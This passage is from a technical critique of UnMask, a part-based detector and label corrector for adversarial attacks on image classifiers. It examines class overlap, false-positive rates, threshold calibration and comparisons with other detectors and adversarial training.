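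The set of birds, dogs and people leaves no such room. A fully visible dog labelled as a bird scores 6/13, or 0.46. If the extractor misses the ears, muzzle, nose and paws, the score rises to 6/9, or 0.67, because only the parts that dogs share with birds remain. Missing parts can therefore help an attack by removing evidence against the wrong label. A real bird whose beak, foot and wing are out of view would yield the same six parts and the same score, so UnMask would have to flag both images or neither.

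Freitas and colleagues observe that class overlap affects UnMask's performance more than the number of classes does. The overlap percentage is a rough guide, though, because it covers the whole set and an attack involves just two classes, so the protection UnMask gives depends on which wrong label the attack produces. Adding cars and trains to the set of birds, dogs and people lowers the overlap from 50% to 29.41%, because the new classes have many parts of their own. A dog labelled as a bird still scores 0.46, but some attacks now produce the label "car" or "train", and these are easy to catch.

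### When confusing similar classes matters

Untargeted attacks often produce a wrong label close to the right one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which wrong labels attacked images receive from classifiers with 1,000 classes. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and made 289,244 adversarial examples that each fooled a network other than the one used to compute it. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were labelled as a different canine. Of those made from pictures of birds, 71.4% were labelled as a different bird. If the wrong label were chosen at random from the other 999 classes, these figures would be about 13% and 6%.

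ImageNet has 130 canine classes, and almost any sensible list of parts would be the same for all of them, so a part-based detector would usually miss an attack that changes one canine class to another. The problem seems to be smaller for manufactured objects, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks stayed within a group of related classes much more often for living things. UnMask's tests used three to five classes at a time, so an attack could not change one dog breed to another.

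Freitas and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a detector only needs to perform well when class overlap is low, because in many uses the classifier must tell a car from a person but not a dog from a cat. Whoever deploys the detector can then choose classes with few parts in common.

For some uses this is right. Suppose a gate opens for cars and stays shut for people and animals. An attack that turns "dog" into "cat" doesn't open it. To open it, the attacker has to make a person or an animal look like a car to the classifier, and cars share no parts with either. Ozbulak and colleagues ask a related question, whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack. If it shouldn't, a detector doesn't need to catch it.

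The reply fails when classes have similar parts but very different consequences, because an attacker who can choose the label will choose it for its consequences. If a camera fines cars for driving in a bus lane, the only label useful to an attacker is "bus", and the lists of parts for cars and buses are identical. Road signs present the same difficulty. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast confusing dog breeds with misreading a road sign and causing an accident, and two signs may each consist of a plate on a post and differ only in what is printed on the plate. Even a home alarm that reports people and ignores pets would be at some risk, because a fully visible person labelled as a dog has a part match of 7/16, or 0.44.

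The advice to select suitable classes is also hard to follow, since the application usually dictates them. A bus-lane camera, for example, needs both "bus" and "car". An operator can merge them into "road vehicle" for the detector while the classifier keeps them separate. This wouldn't catch any more attacks, but it would make clear that the detector protects against attacks that make the classifier confuse a vehicle with a person, not a bus with a car.

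### Images with several objects

All of these examples assume one object per picture. Freitas and colleagues trained the protected classifier only on single-object photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. Their test images also contained a single class each, which they say made the environment more controlled. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, and UnMask puts all the parts it finds into one set, whichever object they belong to.

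Suppose a person stands beside a car, with all 13 of the person's parts and nine of the car's in view. If the classifier correctly outputs "car", the extracted and expected sets share nine parts out of 24, and the score is 0.38. The car alone would have scored 0.82. If an attack changes the label to "person", the score rises to 13/22, or 0.59, so the attacked image looks less suspicious than the original. An attacker who wants the system to overlook the car has succeeded, and because the picture does contain a person, the parts are no evidence against the new label.

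Dividing the number of shared parts by the number of expected parts alone would restore the car's score to 9/11, because the person's parts would no longer count against it. But the detector would ignore the wheels and the saddle in the bicycle example, and it would again penalise hidden parts.

A better solution is to group the parts by object before scoring them. *FLOAT* (2022) presents a method that finds the objects in a scene and marks the parts of each. It predicts object categories and part attributes separately, and enlarges regions of the image to improve results on small objects and parts. On a version of PASCAL-Part with 58 part types, it improved on the best earlier method by 2.0 percentage points in mean intersection over union. A detector built on such a method could score each object separately and accept the label if any object matched it. However, grouping requires a second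 model to recognise whole objects, which may make it easier for attacks on the classifier to transfer.

### Images with no parts to compare

Sometimes the extractor finds no parts, perhaps because the object is far away, the picture is blurred or the attack has disrupted the extractor. Algorithm 1 has no separate rule for this case. The Jaccard similarity to any class that has expected parts is then 0 and the distance is 1. UnMask therefore treats the image the same way as the bicycle labelled as a bird, even though the bicycle's wheels contradict its label and an empty set is no evidence either way.

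When the extractor finds no parts in an image, the measure $c$ is 0/0 and can't determine whether to flag it. Flagging all such images is cautious, but it produces false alarms wherever objects tend to be small or indistinct. Passing them would let an attacker evade detection by hiding every part from the extractor. A detector could instead report that it has too little evidence and send the image to a person or a second check, which would at least separate these cases from real contradictions.

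The expected parts can be missing too. PASCAL-Part marks only the outlines of boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas, because Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues provide just an outline for categories without a consistent set of parts. If the classifier outputs "sofa", the score is 0 if the extractor finds any parts and 0/0 if it finds none. UnMask therefore can't check these four of the 20 classes in its matrix, and its tests include none of them.

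## Detection rates, false alarms and how the tests were built

Lowering UnMask's threshold makes it flag more adversarial images, but also more benign ones. The share of attacks it catches isn't enough to judge it by, because a detector that flags every image catches every attack.

### Rates, curves and thresholds

The detection rate $D$ and the false-positive rate $F$ are shares of two separate groups of images:

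$$D = \frac{\text{adversarial images flagged}}{\text{all adversarial images}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{benign images flagged}}{\text{all benign images}}.$$

UnMask flags an image if the distance $d$, which is 1 minus the part match, is at least the threshold $t$. An operating point is one choice of $t$ together with the detection and false alarm rates it gives. The six photographs below show how these rates change with $t$.

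| Photograph | Label | Status | Distance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Bird | Adversarial | 1 |
| Person, only the head in view | Train | Adversarial | 0.86 |
| Dog, fully visible | Bird | Adversarial | 0.54 |
| Bird behind leaves | Bird | Benign | 0.67 |
| Train seen from a platform | Train | Benign | 0.57 |
| Car with nine parts in view | Car | Benign | 0.18 |

With $t$ at 0.8, UnMask flags the bicycle and the person, so $D$ is 2/3 and $F$ is 0. To catch the dog as well, $t$ has to fall to 0.54 or lower. UnMask then also flags the bird and the train, and $F$ rises to 2/3.

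A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $D$ against $F$ for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it as a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. The six photographs form nine pairs of one adversarial and one benign image. The bicycle and the person outscore all three benign images, and the dog outscores only the car, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

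The AUC covers the whole curve, including false-positive rates that no operator would accept. If 1% of benign images score higher than every adversarial image and the other 99% score lower than all of them, the AUC is 0.99, but the detector can't catch any attack without also flagging that 1%. UnMask can have this problem because $d$ can't exceed 1. A benign image with no extracted part that fits its label gets a distance of 1, the same as the bicycle called a bird. Even at $t = 1$, the strictest threshold that flags anything, UnMask flags all such images, so it can't catch any attack at a false-positive rate below their share of benign images.

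### UnMask's detection test

Freitas and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, checked them by hand, and compared image fingerprints to rule out duplicates of the ImageNet and PASCAL VOC pictures used elsewhere in the project. Each of the four class sets had between 2,351 and 4,129 test photographs, each showing objects of only one class. The protected classifier was either ResNet50 or DenseNet121, another standard network.

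They ran four attacks at two strengths each: PGD and MI-FGSM, both under an L-infinity limit and under an L2 limit. They kept only the attacked images that the classifier got wrong and added the unaltered original of each, so half of every test set was benign. They then varied $t$ to draw the ROC curves.

For cars, people and trains, the set with the lowest class overlap (6.89%), the AUC values with DenseNet121 were:

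| Attack | Weaker limit | Stronger limit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8 and 16 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| PGD, L2 300 and 600 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| MI-FGSM, L-infinity 8 and 16 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| MI-FGSM, L2 300 and 600 | 0.969 | 0.967 |

The paper's headline result, 96.75% of attacks detected at a false-positive rate of 9.66%, comes from MI-FGSM with an L2 limit of 300 on this class set. Freitas and colleagues call it a representative operating point, which is true of the eight attack settings but not of the other class sets. AUC values differ by less than 0.02 across the attack settings, although this one has the highest. The ROC curves are lower for birds, dogs and people, which have a class overlap of 50%, than for the five-class set with an overlap of 23.53%, as expected from their part lists.

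Doubling the attack limit barely changed the AUC, even though it affected the part extractor. With the same network and classes, the share of PGD images that UnMask relabelled correctly fell from 86% to 74% when the L-infinity limit rose from 8 to 16. The AUC probably held up because detection can still work when the extractor fails. If the extractor misses a person's arms and hair, the remaining parts still don't fit "car". If it finds nothing, the distance is 1 and UnMask raises an alarm. The attack gets past UnMask only if the extractor reports parts that belong to the wrong label. This advantage is smaller for classes that share many parts, because missing a few parts can then hide the attack.

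The false-positive rate of 9.66% would probably be higher in use, because the test contained no photographs that mix classes, such as a car beside a person, and these tend to match their labels less well. Chance is a smaller concern, since with about 2,350 benign photographs the margin of error is roughly 1.2 percentage points either way.

### How many alarms are real

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that someone attacked the image. This probability is called precision, and it depends on the share $p$ of incoming images that are adversarial:

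$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

If 1% of 10,000 images are adversarial, UnMask at its headline operating point catches about 97 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 9.66% of the 9,900 benign images, or about 956, so only about one in eleven flagged images is adversarial.

| Adversarial share | Attacks among 10,000 images | Attacks caught | Benign images flagged | Alarms that are real |
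|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 965 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 97 | 956 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,838 | 483 | 91% |

The last row matches the mix in UnMask's test set. The detector is equally good in all three rows, but an operator would trust its alarms in the last row and soon learn to ignore them in the first. For half the alarms to be real with no loss of detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 1% when 1% of images are adversarial, and to just under 0.1% when 0.1% are.

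A detection rate of 96.75% also gives less protection than it may seem to if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each adversarial image independently has a 3.25% chance of evading detection, an attacker who submits 21 has an even chance that at least one will. Real attempts may not be independent, since an attacker can learn which kinds of image work.

The best threshold therefore depends on how common attacks are. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, worked this out for a detector that looks for unusual changes between the layers of the protected classifier. They count a benign image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector doesn't flag it. They count an attacked image as handled correctly if the detector flags it or the classifier gets it right anyway. With $C$ and $R$ for these two shares, the accuracy of the whole system is

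$$A = (1-p)\,C + p\,R.$$

They tested false-positive rates from 1% to 30% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the one-step method at a limit of 8. A false-positive rate of 1% gave the highest accuracy when up to 10% of images were attacked. The best rate rose to 10% when half the images were attacked, and to 20% when 90% were. An operator who tuned a detector for accuracy on a test set where half the images were attacked would therefore choose a threshold that raises too many alarms in ordinary use. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which will rarely be true. Missing an attack on a security gate may do far more harm than briefly delaying a legitimate visitor.

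### When the classifier is wrong without an attack

When the detector flags a benign image that the classifier mislabeled, the result is hard to count as either a correct detection or a false alarm, because the label is wrong but the image is not adversarial.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, count such an alarm as a success. They studied AmI, a detector for face recognition. It runs the classifier and a second version of the same network, adjusted to rely more on features such as eyes and noses, and raises an alarm if the two name different people. If X is the person in the photograph and Y and Z are other people, there are five possible outcomes:

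| Person shown | Classifier's answer | Second version's answer | Alarm? | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | No | True negative |
| X | X | Y | Yes | False positive |
| X | Y | X | Yes | True positive |
| X | Y | Z | Yes | True positive |
| X | Y | Y | No | False negative |

In the fourth row, the two versions of the network give different wrong answers, which triggers an alarm. In the fifth row, they make the same mistake, so the detector raises no alarm. The same outcomes apply to UnMask if we replace the second version's answer with the class that best fits the extracted parts, although UnMask uses a threshold and can accept a label that isn't the best match.

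Ma and colleagues treat an image as benign if the classifier names the right person and as adversarial if it doesn't, whether or not anyone altered the photograph. Flagging an unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong therefore counts as a true positive, and flagging an attacked image that it gets right counts as a false positive. The test measures how well a detector finds misclassifications rather than attacks.

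The choice of rule has a limited effect on UnMask's false-positive rate. The two classifiers mislabelled only 2% to 3% of the benign photographs of cars, people and trains. Even if UnMask flagged all of these, leaving them out of the count would lower the rate only from 9.66% to about 7%. At least two thirds of the false alarms must therefore have been on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The likely causes are hidden parts and extractor errors.

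The rule would matter more for a less accurate classifier. Yun and colleagues' classifier labelled 92.49% of benign images correctly. With the detector set to a false-positive rate of 5%, 88.70% of benign images were correctly labelled and not flagged. The flagged 5% therefore included about 3.8 percentage points of correctly labelled images and about 1.2 of mislabelled ones. Only 7.5% of the images were mislabelled, so the detector flagged mislabelled images about four times as often as correctly labelled ones. The difference is probably larger for UnMask, because it directly checks whether the label fits.

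Whether an alarm on a benign image that the classifier mislabelled should count as a false positive depends on what happens after the alarm. If it starts a search for an intruder, it wastes the investigators' time, but if it only stops a gate from opening, it prevents an error, even though no attacker caused that error. Researchers could serve both kinds of user by reporting the false-positive rate separately for benign images that the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled.

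The attacked images in the UnMask test also include photographs that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. For cars, people and trains, Freitas and colleagues list 4,702 images for MI-FGSM, exactly twice the 2,351 test photographs, so every photograph must have counted as successfully attacked, including the roughly 2% that ResNet50 already got wrong. This probably raised the detection rate and the false-positive rate slightly, because a label that doesn't fit the parts looks suspicious both before and after the attack. *VoteAlign* avoids this by counting only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

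### How strong the attacks were

A test of a detector is only as demanding as its attacks, and the accuracy of the undefended classifier shows how well the attacks worked. These are the figures for ResNet50:

| Classes | No attack | PGD, L-infinity 8 | PGD, L-infinity 16 | MI-FGSM, L-infinity 8 | PGD, L2 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, person, train | 98% | 31% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Bird, dog, person | 97% | 24% | 19% | 0% | 1% |
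| Bottle, car, dog, person, train | 97% | 17% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Bird, car, dog, person, train | 97% | 22% | 17% | 0% | 4% |

With an L-infinity limit of 8, MI-FGSM fooled ResNet50 on essentially every photograph, while PGD failed on 17% to 31% of them. Both attacks had full access to the network and worked under the same limit, so PGD missed changes that would have fooled the network. The last column supports this, because PGD was more effective under an L2 limit of 300, which allows far less total change than an L-infinity limit of 8.

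PGD can be a strong attack. When Yun and colleagues ran it for 50 steps at the same L-infinity limit, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In their abstract, Freitas and colleagues call PGD the current strongest attack, but it was the weaker of the two attacks in their L-infinity tests. It isn't clear why, since they mention 20 steps of size 2 as common practice, which is enough to reach a limit of 16.

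The detection test included only successful attacks, so it left out the images on which PGD failed. At a limit of 16, Freitas and colleagues excluded 22% of the attacked photographs of cars, people and trains, reducing the set from 4,702 images to 3,648. Including them would have made the detection rate much lower, because an attacked car that the classifier still labels a car matches its label about as well as a benign one. If UnMask flagged 95% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones, it would flag about 76% of all the attacked images.

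Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable for a detector that checks labels, because a correct label does no harm. But it limits the results to images on which a weak attack fooled the classifier. A stronger version of PGD would have fooled it on the rest too, and nobody knows how UnMask would have scored those images. The MI-FGSM results suggest that leaving them out had little effect, since that attack succeeded on nearly all the photographs and UnMask's AUC was slightly higher against it than against PGD.

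### How recent papers report detection

Many papers still lead with measures that do not show the false-positive rate. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy, AUC and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, on test sets that are half adversarial. Its detector computes 51 statistics of an image, such as the strength of its fine detail, and reaches 99.75% accuracy against the one-step attack. Because half the test images are clean, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5%. Among 10,000 images of which 1% are adversarial, that would mean between zero and about 50 false alarms.

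A useless detector can also have high accuracy. If 1% of images are adversarial, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, while UnMask is only 90% accurate at its headline operating point.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at a given threshold. *GraphRectify* reports an average AUC of 0.877, but a detector accuracy of only 0.708 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The paper cites the classifier's accuracy of about 9% under attack as evidence that the attacks worked. Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere in the paper they report a detection rate of 93.87% at a false-positive rate of 50%. A curve through that point can't have an AUC above 0.97, so the two results must come from different versions of the experiment.

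*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) lists the detection rate for each attack with no false-positive rates beside them, which makes the results hard to interpret. The breakdown by attack is still useful because an average would hide large differences. One rival detector in the comparison caught 95.3% of PGD images but only 59.9% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Other recent papers report how many attacks the detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) give the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the false-positive rate at which their detector catches 95% of attacks. Their main image test used 200 benign and 200 adversarial images per attack, so a false-positive rate of 1% means two benign images were flagged. Even if a detector flagged none of the benign images, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high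 as 1.5%. They also allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. Changes that large are often easy for a person to see, and probably easier for a detector to find.

*VoteAlign* has much stronger evidence at low false-alarm rates. Its detector, which protects the image-text matching model CLIP, flagged 27 of 100,000 benign images and caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks. If 0.1% of images were adversarial, roughly four in five of its alarms would be real, compared with one in a hundred for UnMask. It isn't necessarily better for every purpose, because it was trained on PGD images with the same perturbation limit as those in the test. UnMask never trains on adversarial images, so it can't become too specialised in one attack.

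### Setting the threshold before the test

An operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which future images will be adversarial. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) therefore sets the threshold before testing, using a separate collection of benign images and a target false-positive rate of 2%. It reports precision on a test set that is half adversarial and half benign, which makes precision higher than it would be if attacks were rare. A detector with a false-positive rate of 2% that caught 95% of attacks would have a precision of 98% on such a set, but only 32% if 1% of images were adversarial.

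Yun and colleagues give an exact rule for choosing the threshold. They score $n$ benign images, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st score, and the detector flags anything above it. If future benign images resemble those 5,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, averaged over the possible calibration sets. In their test, the rate on new images was 5.58%. With only 100 calibration images, it varied much more and exceeded 8% in the worst twentieth of trials.

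The guaranteed false alarm rate no longer holds when the images differ from those used to set the threshold. With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures, the detector flagged 35% of benign pictures with added random noise and 79% of heavily pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on similar pictures brought both rates back to about 5%. UnMask's threshold would also need to be reset for new kinds of images. If an operator set it on Flickr photographs of single objects and then used UnMask with a street camera, false alarms could be much more frequent, because street scenes contain crowds, distant objects and hidden parts.

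### What a fair comparison needs

These differences make it impossible to rank detectors by the figures in their papers. For example, GraphRectify's AUC of 0.877 is lower than UnMask's 0.95 to 0.969, but only GraphRectify was tested against attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

*VoteAlign* comes closest to a fair comparison. It tests every detector with the same classifier, the same attacked images and the same rule for counting an attack as successful. It sets the thresholds on separate benign images, aiming for the same false-positive rate for every detector. *VoteAlign*'s detector caught more attacks and flagged fewer benign images than its strongest rival, which caught 95.56% of attacks and flagged 89 of the 100,000 benign images. Any such comparison should also include the classifier's accuracy under attack, because it would reveal a weak attack like the PGD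 runs in the UnMask paper.

Detection rates for detectors that check parts also need to be broken down by true class and wrong label, because some wrong labels are much easier to catch than others. If a different attack or classifier produced a different mix of wrong labels, the overall detection rate would change even with the same detector. A table with a row for each true class and a column for each wrong label would let operators look up the detection rate for the mistakes that matter to them, such as a person labelled as a car at a gate that opens for cars.

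## Using the parts to restore the correct label

When a detector flags an image as adversarial, the predicted label can't be trusted, but some systems still need a correct label to act on. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects an attack on a stop sign. If the car discards the image, it drives past the sign. If it brakes at every alarm, it will also stop where it shouldn't, for instance when the attacked sign showed a speed limit. The car needs the original label, and UnMask tries to recover such labels from the parts it has already extracted.

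### The correction rule

UnMask keeps the classifier's label $\hat{y}$ if the distance $d$ is below the threshold $t$. Otherwise, as Freitas and colleagues explain in their prose, it compares the extracted parts $f_r$ with the expected parts of every class and outputs the class that fits best:

$$p = \begin{cases} \hat{y} & \text{if } d < t, \\ \arg\max_{c \in C} \, J(f_r, V[c]) & \text{if } d \geq t. \end{cases}$$

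Here $J$ is the same Jaccard similarity as in the detection step, $C$ is the set of possible classes, and $V[c]$ is the list of parts expected of class $c$.

The relabeling line of Algorithm 1 in the paper has two errors. It selects the smallest similarity instead of the largest, and it uses the expected parts of the rejected label instead of the parts extracted from the image. A program that followed it literally would ignore what the image shows. With cars, people and trains as the only classes, it would relabel every flagged "car" as a person, because people share no parts with cars. The published accuracies are far too high for that, so the experiments must have used the rule described in the paper's text.

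Suppose the classes are bird, dog and person, and an attack makes the classifier label a dog as a bird. With $t$ at 0.6, the outcome depends on which of the dog's ten parts the extractor finds:

| Parts found | Match with bird | Match with dog | Match with person | Alarm? | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, eye, head, leg, muzzle, nose, paw | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.33 | Yes | Dog |
| Ear, eye, head | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Yes | Dog |
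| Eye, head, leg | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Yes | Bird |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Three-way tie |

UnMask flags the image in every row but restores the correct label only in the first two. In the third, all three classes have an eye, a head and a leg, so these parts can't distinguish between them. Jaccard similarity is then highest for the class with the shortest parts list, which is the bird with nine parts, so UnMask returns the label it has just rejected.

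UnMask could avoid this by ruling out the rejected label, but after a false alarm that would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The half-hidden bird from the scoring examples, with only its beak, eye and head in view, has a part match of 0.33, which sets off a false alarm at the same threshold. A dog would score 0.18 and a person 0.14, so the current correction rule still returns "bird".

Classes with identical part lists always tie. This affects the bicycle, the example Freitas and colleagues use to introduce the method. After they merged its chainwheel into "wheel", it has the same four parts as a motorbike: a handlebar, a headlight, a saddle and wheels. If the extractor finds the wheels, saddle and handlebar, both classes score 0.75. UnMask can rule out a bird, but its choice between bicycle and motorbike would depend on something arbitrary, such as which class comes first in the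 table. Reporting both would be more honest, and "bicycle or motorbike" is good enough for some purposes.

### How often UnMask restores the label

Freitas and colleagues tested correction on attacked images only. These are the percentages that UnMask labelled correctly with ResNet50 as the protected classifier, as they report them:

| Attack and limit | Car, person, train | Bird, dog, person | Bottle, car, dog, person, train | Bird, car, dog, person, train |
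|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| PGD, L-infinity 8 | 85 | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| PGD, L-infinity 16 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 61 |
| PGD, L2 300 | 92 | 89 | 91 | 88 |
| PGD, L2 600 | 91 | 85 | 89 | 84 |
| MI-FGSM, L-infinity 8 | 82 | 77 | 79 | 73 |
| MI-FGSM, L-infinity 16 | 68 | 63 | 63 | 55 |
| MI-FGSM, L2 300 | 92 | 89 | 91 | 87 |
| MI-FGSM, L2 600 | 91 | 85 | 89 | 84 |

With DenseNet121, 30 of the 32 results under attack are within two percentage points of these. The "up to 93%" in the abstract is the highest result, for cars, people and trains under PGD with an L2 limit of 300. MI-FGSM with an L-infinity limit of 16 lowers accuracy the most, to between 55% and 68% with ResNet50.

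These figures are less impressive when compared with guessing. A successful attack always produces a wrong label, so a corrector that knew an image was adversarial could rule out that label and pick another at random. It would be right half the time with three classes and a quarter of the time with five. UnMask's 63% for birds, dogs and people under the strongest attack is only 13 points better than guessing. Its 55% in the last column is the lowest figure in the table but is 30 points better than guessing. Guessing would almost never work with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a part-based corrector would also have to choose between many more near-identical lists of parts.

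Freitas and colleagues conclude that class overlap matters more than the number of classes, because under MI-FGSM at a limit of 8, UnMask does better on the five classes with 23.53% overlap than on the three with 50% (79% against 77%). But the other set of five has an overlap of only 29.41%, and UnMask does worse on it than on the set of three in every row of the table. This set of five adds cars and trains to the birds, dogs and people in the set of three, so UnMask still has to distinguish dogs from birds, with two more possible labels. The two sets of five differ only in whether they include bottles or birds, and under attack UnMask scores three to eight points lower on the set with birds. Which classes resemble each other therefore seems to matter more than the average overlap.

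The undefended classifiers label 97% to 98% of benign images correctly, and UnMask labels 91% to 94% correctly. UnMask's benign accuracy is the same for both networks in all four class sets, and Freitas and colleagues give no threshold for this test, so they probably relabelled every image from its parts, whether or not the detector would have flagged it. In that case, UnMask would have worked like ROCK, a later defence that always classifies from parts.

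In normal use, UnMask would relabel only the images it flagged, so it would lose less accuracy on benign images but leave the wrong label on any attack it missed. At the headline operating point, UnMask misses 3.25% of attacks and the parts give the right label for 92% of attacked images, so the combined system would label between 89% and 92% of attacked images correctly. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because the correction rule would often mislabel an image whose parts fit the wrong label well enough to escape detection.

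### The comparison with adversarial training

Freitas and colleagues report that UnMask is on average 31.18 percentage points more accurate under attack than adversarial training. Averaging the 64 pairs of results in their table gives 31.8, a small discrepancy that might come from rounding or a misprint. The lead varies a great deal between attacks. Averaged over both networks and all four class sets, the percentages of correct labels are:

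| Attack and limit | UnMask | Adversarial training | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8 | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| PGD, L-infinity 16 | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| PGD, L2 300 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| PGD, L2 600 | 87 | 54 | 33 |
| MI-FGSM, L-infinity 8 | 78 | 22 | 56 |
| MI-FGSM, L-infinity 16 | 62 | 1 | 61 |
| MI-FGSM, L2 300 | 90 | 79 | 11 |
| MI-FGSM, L2 600 | 87 | 55 | 32 |

Excluding the two MI-FGSM attacks under an L-infinity limit, the average lead is 23 points. On benign images the two methods are about equal, at 92.5% for UnMask and 93% for adversarial training.

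Whether this comparison is fair depends on which network the attacker used to compute the images. Freitas and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about UnMask's part extractor, so it was tested only on images designed to fool a different network. If they computed the attacks in the other column on the adversarially trained classifier itself, that classifier faced a much harder test.

Neither the paper nor the code page states which network was used to compute the adversarial images, but the results suggest that the adversarially trained classifier was attacked directly. Under MI-FGSM at a limit of 16, its accuracy falls from at least 90% to between 0% and 3%. Images computed for another network would be unlikely to reduce accuracy that much in a classifier trained to resist attack. The part extractor had no such training, and images computed for another network still left it with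 enough parts to give the right label 62% of the time. Checking this would require training the baseline again, because the code page offers only one protected classifier and the part extractor for download.

The comparison is still useful to an operator deciding whether to harden a classifier or keep a second model secret when an attacker has a complete copy of the classifier. The second model worked better in these tests, but some of its advantage came from the secrecy. To find out whether parts are a more robust basis for classification, Freitas and colleagues would have had to attack the extractor directly too, or test both defences on the same adversarial images, computed on an unprotected network.

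The choice of training limit also affected the result. Freitas and colleagues tried six limits for adversarial training, from 1 to 16, and chose 4 because it gave the best average accuracy on validation images across all the attacks and the benign images. That is a sensible way to choose one setting, but it meant testing the classifier against L-infinity changes two and four times as large as those it had trained on. The extractor also learned from part masks, which the adversarially trained classifier didn't have. Freitas and colleagues note that the two defences can be combined, because UnMask can protect an adversarially trained classifier as well as an ordinary one.

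### A second set of results from Leiden

In a 2021 thesis at Leiden University, Xiong reran UnMask and then tried to improve it. With DenseNet121 as the protected classifier, UnMask correctly labelled an average of 80.48% of attacked images. After rounding, 31 of the 32 individual results match those Freitas and colleagues published for that network. This close agreement suggests that Xiong reused much of their material, probably including the trained extractor. The thesis therefore confirms the original calculations, but it doesn't show that a newly trained extractor would do as well.

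Xiong's improved version reached 87.01%. The largest gain was against MI-FGSM with an L-infinity limit of 16, where the average over the four class sets rose from 61.88% to 77.42%. The change consisted of four feature denoising blocks. An image classifier turns a picture into a series of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where it has found certain patterns, and attacks leave spurious activity in these maps. A denoising block replaces each value $x_i$ in a map with a weighted average of all the values,

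$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j,$$

where $f$ gives more weight to values similar to $x_i$, and $C(x)$ makes the weights add up to 1. The block then processes the result and adds it to the original map.

Xiong put these blocks in the protected classifier, although the correction rule uses only the parts that the extractor finds. The gain probably comes from a change in the adversarial images, because the attacker computes them on the protected classifier. Images computed on the new network seem to have caused fewer errors in the extractor. They also caused fewer errors in the classifier itself, which labelled 18.33% of them correctly without UnMask, compared with about 6% for the original network. Doubling the L2 limit lowered UnMask's accuracy by two to four points with the original network, but made almost no difference with the new one.

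The blocks may not account for all of the improvement, because Xiong also replaced DenseNet121 with a larger network, ResNet101. In a preliminary test with only dogs and birds, that replacement alone raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 80.8%. Testing UnMask on the full data with ResNet101 but without the blocks would have separated the two effects. The extractor is no more robust than before, and the change would not affect an attacker who computed images on some other network.

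### Why detection needs less evidence than correction

To detect an attack, UnMask makes one comparison. It needs the extracted parts to fit the predicted class badly:

$$J(f_r, V[\hat{y}]) \leq 1 - t.$$

To correct the label, it needs the true class $y$ to beat every other class:

$$J(f_r, V[y]) > J(f_r, V[c]) \quad \text{for all } c \neq y.$$

Missing parts tend to harm correction more than detection. A single wheel contradicts the label "bird", but it fits five of the 20 classes in UnMask's matrix, so the wheel alone can't identify the correct one. When the attack limits doubled, UnMask's detection scores barely changed, but its correction accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell by 12 to 20 points.

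There is a theoretical result that seems to contradict this. Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that a robust detector can always be turned into a robust classifier, though only for attacks half as large. Take a classifier and its detector together as one function $f$, which outputs either a class or "reject". Call an image $x$ safe at distance $\epsilon$ if two conditions hold:

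- $f$ gives $x$ itself the correct label and doesn't reject it.
- For every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, $f$ either gives the correct label or rejects.

The theorem states that there is a classifier $g$, which never rejects, that correctly labels every image within $\epsilon/2$ of any safe image.

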